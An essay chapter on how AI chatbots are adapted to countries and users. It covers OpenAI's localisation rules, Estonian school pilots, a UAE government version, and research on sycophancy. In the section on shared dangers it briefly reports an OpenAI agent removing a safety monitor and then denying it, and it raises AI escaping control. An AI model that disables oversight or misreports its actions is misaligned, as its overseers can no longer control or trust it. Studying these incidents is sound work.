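The trial compared advice with small talk, so it did not test whether advice fitted to people's values works better than general advice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people who face a real decision to get either fitted or general advice, then following them for a year or two. For people deciding whether to take a distant job, researchers would need to ask about money, friendships, health and regret, and they should probably ask the participants' parents too.

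## What should stay the same everywhere, and who may change the rest?

A chatbot that advises a young woman about a job in a distant city could begin with her career or with her parents, depending on what she values, but it should give her the same facts about rent either way. Most schemes for adapting AI make a similar distinction between the facts and protections that everyone gets and the manner of answering, which can vary. This distinction is harder to maintain when a government wants to change the answers, and companies now offer governments their own versions of AI systems.

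### OpenAI's rules for local versions

In May 2025, OpenAI began offering governments help with data centres and a ChatGPT adapted to their country's language and culture. OpenAI (2025) presented this programme, OpenAI for Countries, as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains what a local version may change. These rules build on the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models' behaviour.

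| What a government might want to change | Rule | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Language, accent, tone, curriculum | May vary | Everywhere |
| Substance and balance of facts | May not vary, unless the law requires it | ChatGPT for consumers |
| Material removed or added for legal reasons | ChatGPT must disclose it in each answer | ChatGPT for consumers |
| Limits on persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction | May not vary | Everywhere |

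OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids localisation to override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore pass a law that changes what ChatGPT leaves out, but users should be able to tell that something is missing. Suppose a country bans the promotion of homosexuality, and a student there asks for a history of marriage law. ChatGPT would have to tell him that it had left out material on same-sex couples because of national law, without saying what it was. He could then look elsewhere, but if he knows little about the subject, he can't judge how much the missing material matters.

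Notices also suit deletions better than slight changes across all of a model's answers. A filter that deletes a paragraph leaves a gap that a notice can describe. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through additional training. If that training made all of a model's answers slightly more favorable to the ruling party, no single answer would have a gap to report. Outsiders could look for such a change by putting the same few hundred questions to the local and global versions, then asking people who don't know which is which to compare the answers.

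A bigger weakness is that the promises about facts and notices cover only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT for their members to keep the same promises, but doesn't require it, and points out that people can always use the consumer version. That is a reasonable answer for an office worker with her own phone, but less so for a pupil whose school allows only the school's version. It doesn't help a citizen when an official uses the ministry's version to check her benefit claim.

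### Schools in Estonia

OpenAI's example of localisation was a pilot in Estonian schools, part of a national programme called AI Leap. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. Pupils got access in late January 2026, months after their teachers, because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until the law changed in December. The state and the private sector each pay half the cost, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

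Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada, described a plan to give pupils versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that guide them towards a solution instead of supplying it at once. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists worked with scientists from OpenAI on the school version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* mentions prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture.

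These changes are well within the rules, since they affect how the chatbot teaches rather than what it presents as true. The main change would probably suit schools in most countries, not just those in Estonia. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts, up from 59% in December. That shows teachers were willing to try the tools, but not that pupils learned more. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes such deployments as research partnerships that will measure learning, so better evidence may follow.

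### A government version in the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion. Everyone else in the country would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law prohibited an answer.

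Nine months later, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering government, investment and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). In a pilot on food imports, OpenAI's models help officials check applications against the regulations. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. This protects importers who want to challenge a refusal. A separate five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

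These uses are much less political than the chatbot in the February report, but they don't show whether that chatbot will follow the monarchy's line. Doing so might not break OpenAI's rules. The promise about the balance of facts doesn't apply to a version made for an organisation. The universal limits do forbid manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes", but it is unclear what that rules out in a country with no political parties. OpenAI would have to interpret its own rules, and it has a financial interest in how it does so. An investment firm backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti notes that Altman was seeking another $50 billion and that Abu Dhabi might prove crucial to raising it.

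### Layers of permission

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies more on its models' judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution, published in January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help make biological weapons or help a group seize illegitimate control of society. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but may not use it against their users. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look elsewhere.

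A pupil using a restricted school chatbot might be better off under Anthropic's rule, because it covers products that other organisations build. An adult using ChatGPT at home gets a more informative notice under OpenAI's rule, which requires the notice to include the reason. Anthropic also exempts some specialised models from its constitution, so these protections might not apply to one commissioned by a government.

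OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. It also added guidance on following social norms and using memories of past chats, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The universal limits stayed the same. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI treated the material in the former "Love humanity" section as a matter of style and removed most of it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the rules are better evidence of what the company intends than of how its models behave for users.

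Both companies' rules resemble a scheme that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). It has three layers, each of which works within the limits of the one above. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines might have these:

| Layer | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Society, mainly through law | It may not help anyone poison another person |
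| Provider's rules | The company | It must warn of dangerous drug combinations |
| Personal settings | The user | It gives short answers in Bengali |

The user can ask for short answers, but can't use that setting to remove a warning about two drugs that are dangerous together. The scheme works well if the laws in the top layer are just. But that layer would include a law against informing gay men about HIV as well as a law against helping poisoners. The law itself needs limits, and the purpose of human rights is to set them.

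OpenAI's universal limits offer some protection against harmful laws, since they apply whatever a government legislates. But OpenAI also uses its highest-level rules to stop models from breaking the law, and when two such rules conflict, it tells the model to do nothing. That is the right result if the police want help compiling a list of gay men because the law requires one, but a bad result if a nurse needs information that the law forbids and her patient will suffer without it.

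### Flattery and common facts

The more a chatbot adapts to its users, the more easily it can end up flattering them. The Stanford researchers found that people prefer chatbots that take their side in quarrels. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether chatbots agree with users more when given information about them. They collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. A stored profile of the user tended to increase agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models echoed people's viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately, so better personalisation may produce more flattery.

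A chatbot's agreement can also harden people's beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had more than 3,000 people talk to chatbots, many of them about a political issue. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a conversation with one that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to agree with people or challenge them, so ordinary products may have weaker effects, and a single conversation can't show how long the change lasts.

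OpenAI tells its models not to flatter. It also treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users can change only by asking explicitly, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A model should therefore not assume that a user wants a one-sided answer, though the user can request one.

When chatbots adapt to each user, people can lose a common set of facts even if every answer is accurate. Suppose a town is about to vote on a flood barrier. One resident dislikes taxes, so his chatbot tells him what the barrier would cost. His neighbour worries about floods, so hers tells her how many houses the last flood damaged. Both answers are true, but the two residents arrive at the meeting with different facts. OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts would require both chatbots to mention the cost and the damage.

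Defenders of personalisation can reply that a uniform model narrows opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. If everyone used the same assistant, it would push them all the same way, and the 21 models in the Meta survey did lean the same way, towards secular and self-expressive answers. A uniform model's mistakes would also be harder to notice, because people would have no differing answers to compare.

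These dangers call for different remedies, and a developer can use both. The two residents' chatbots should give them the same figures and the main arguments on each side, but need not recommend the same vote. The experiments were short, so nobody knows whether years of use would do more to divide people or to make them alike.

### Who speaks for a place?

In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels argues that human values are too diverse for one universal model. He once asked Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent Chinese AI entrepreneur, whether censorship would distort China's models. Lee replied that different cultures censor different things. Gardels gives the examples of criticism of the Party in China, speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world.

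This comparison treats a state's orders as if they were a culture's preferences. China's internet regulator announced that generated content should "embody core socialist values", and companies there can't lawfully ignore the rule. By contrast, an American who finds one chatbot too cautious about race can switch to another. Many Chinese people may support the rule, but its existence doesn't show that they do, especially when it also limits what they can say about it.

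Coeckelbergh worries that nationalism can exploit cultural difference. Governments often want to favour their own cultural norms and to control data and algorithms in the name of "digital sovereignty". Nationalists may then treat differences between cultures as unbridgeable, which leaves no reason to talk. His criticism extends beyond authoritarian states. The United States and the European Union appeal to human rights in their competition with China, while China appeals to social stability. One way to tell whether a government is protecting its culture or controlling its people is to check whether it lets them use other versions of an AI system. If people want the local version, most of them should choose it even when they have alternatives.

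A democratic government may not speak for everyone either. Roughly a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and in 2024 the state began switching all schools to teaching in Estonian. Suppose a Russian-speaking pupil asks her school's chatbot to explain a chemistry problem in Russian. The government wants pupils to become fluent in Estonian, and most voters may agree. Some Russian-speaking parents want to keep their language in schools, while others care more about their children's job prospects. The pupil wants to pass tomorrow's test. The government can fairly choose the language of the exam, because universities and employers rely on the results, but it has a much weaker reason to deny her one explanation she can understand.

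### Company, state, community or user

A company can refuse when a government asks for help with persecution, and in a dictatorship there may be nobody else who can. But the people who live under the company's rules can't vote it out. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, but staff from various departments approve the final text. OpenAI invites public feedback. It says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions are good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but it still makes moral judgments when it writes the spec's limits.

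OpenAI isn't independent of its own government either. It runs OpenAI for Countries in coordination with the US government, and a US Commerce Department export programme supports the partnership with Chile that OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to Gardels, Arthur Mensch, who founded the French AI company Mistral, has complained that without a European champion "the road map gets set by the United States". A French company might understand French users better, but they still wouldn't have a vote in its decisions.

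An elected state has a better claim than a company to decide what schools teach or what counts as a crime, because voters can remove its government and courts can hold it to the law. But a state also has the most to gain from controlling what its critics can read, and only a state has a police force to punish them. Elections reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a majority can vote to silence a minority.

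Communities often have knowledge that companies and ministries lack, as Te Hiku's language specialists did. But someone has to decide who belongs to a community and who speaks for it, and dissenters may be denied both membership and a say. People also belong to several communities at once. A deaf Russian speaker in Tallinn may want her chatbot's sign-language settings to come from deaf people but not want advice from leaders of the Russian minority.

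The user usually knows most about her own life and bears many of the consequences of her choices. Others bear some of them too, as Tomas did when Nadia took more water, and a user who enjoys flattery may choose badly even for herself. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the 2026 Model Spec says that if someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can point that out but shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision she has already made. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine act on what people would want if they knew more.

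Since each decider fails in a different way, it makes sense to divide the decisions between them, as polycentric governance does. For the school chatbot, the division might be:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it may ever help with serious violence | All countries, through a common ban | Nobody locally |
| What the curriculum covers and which language exams use | The elected government | Voters and courts |
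| Which local examples it uses | Teachers, with parents and pupils | An independent complaints body |
| How it explains a problem | The pupil | The teacher, for instance in a language lesson |

This doesn't remove the conflicts. For example, a government could say that teaching the history of its own crimes is a curriculum decision. But it would have to make that claim openly, and a court or complaints body could reject it.

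### Dangers that reach everyone

The common ban in the first row depends on an argument that critics of universal language sometimes overlook, which is that some dangers of AI cross borders. If somebody used an AI model to create a highly contagious virus, other countries' rules about AI wouldn't keep it out. A very capable system that escaped its developers' control could also harm people who had never used it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin reports. That incident was far from a catastrophe, but similar behaviour would be much more dangerous in a system that people couldn't stop. Küng had argued long before that threats to survival give people a shared responsibility for the planet.

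The argument justifies speaking of humanity as a whole when the subject is avoiding such catastrophes. A ban on helping to make deadly viruses protects people in Lagos only if it binds developers in California and Shenzhen. People can support it without changing their views on marriage or religion. But people who share a danger may still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. A healthy 30-year-old might want developers to spend two more years testing a powerful model. A woman with a cancer that the model could help cure has a reason to want it sooner, even though she also wants to avoid a catastrophe.

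A shared danger doesn't threaten everyone equally, either. Suppose a virus made with AI would infect 4 million people in each of two countries with equal populations. It would kill 0.5% of those infected in the richer country, which has enough hospital beds, and 2% in the poorer one. Suppose also that delaying a model's release for six months of safety tests would cut the chance of this outbreak from 2% to 1%.

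| | Deaths if there is an outbreak | Expected deaths prevented by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 20,000 | 200 |
| Poorer country | 80,000 | 800 |
| Both | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If the developer is in the richer country and that country's government counts only its own citizens, the government will weigh the delay against 200 deaths instead of 1,000. It might allow the release even though the delay would be worthwhile for the two countries together.

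People in the poorer country therefore need a say in the decision, and facing the same danger as everyone else doesn't give them one. OpenAI writes that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used", but humanity has no vote on when the company releases a model. The company could reply that safety decisions require expertise and sometimes speed. That is a good reason to let experts act in an emergency, but not to let them decide alone, months in advance, how much risk other people should accept.

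Coeckelbergh considers a more ambitious solution, drawing on Henrik Sætra, who applies Hobbes's argument for government to states as well as individuals. Just as people need a government to keep the peace among them, states may need a global authority to stop them from racing ahead with AI in ways that harm everyone. Such an authority could itself become oppressive, and its voting rules would be contentious. One vote per state would give Tuvalu as much say as India, while one vote per person would let a few large countries outvote most of the others. A treaty that covered only a handful of catastrophic dangers would require less trust. It could set the same tests for every developer and give countries with weak health systems reserved seats on the body that decides whether a model has passed.
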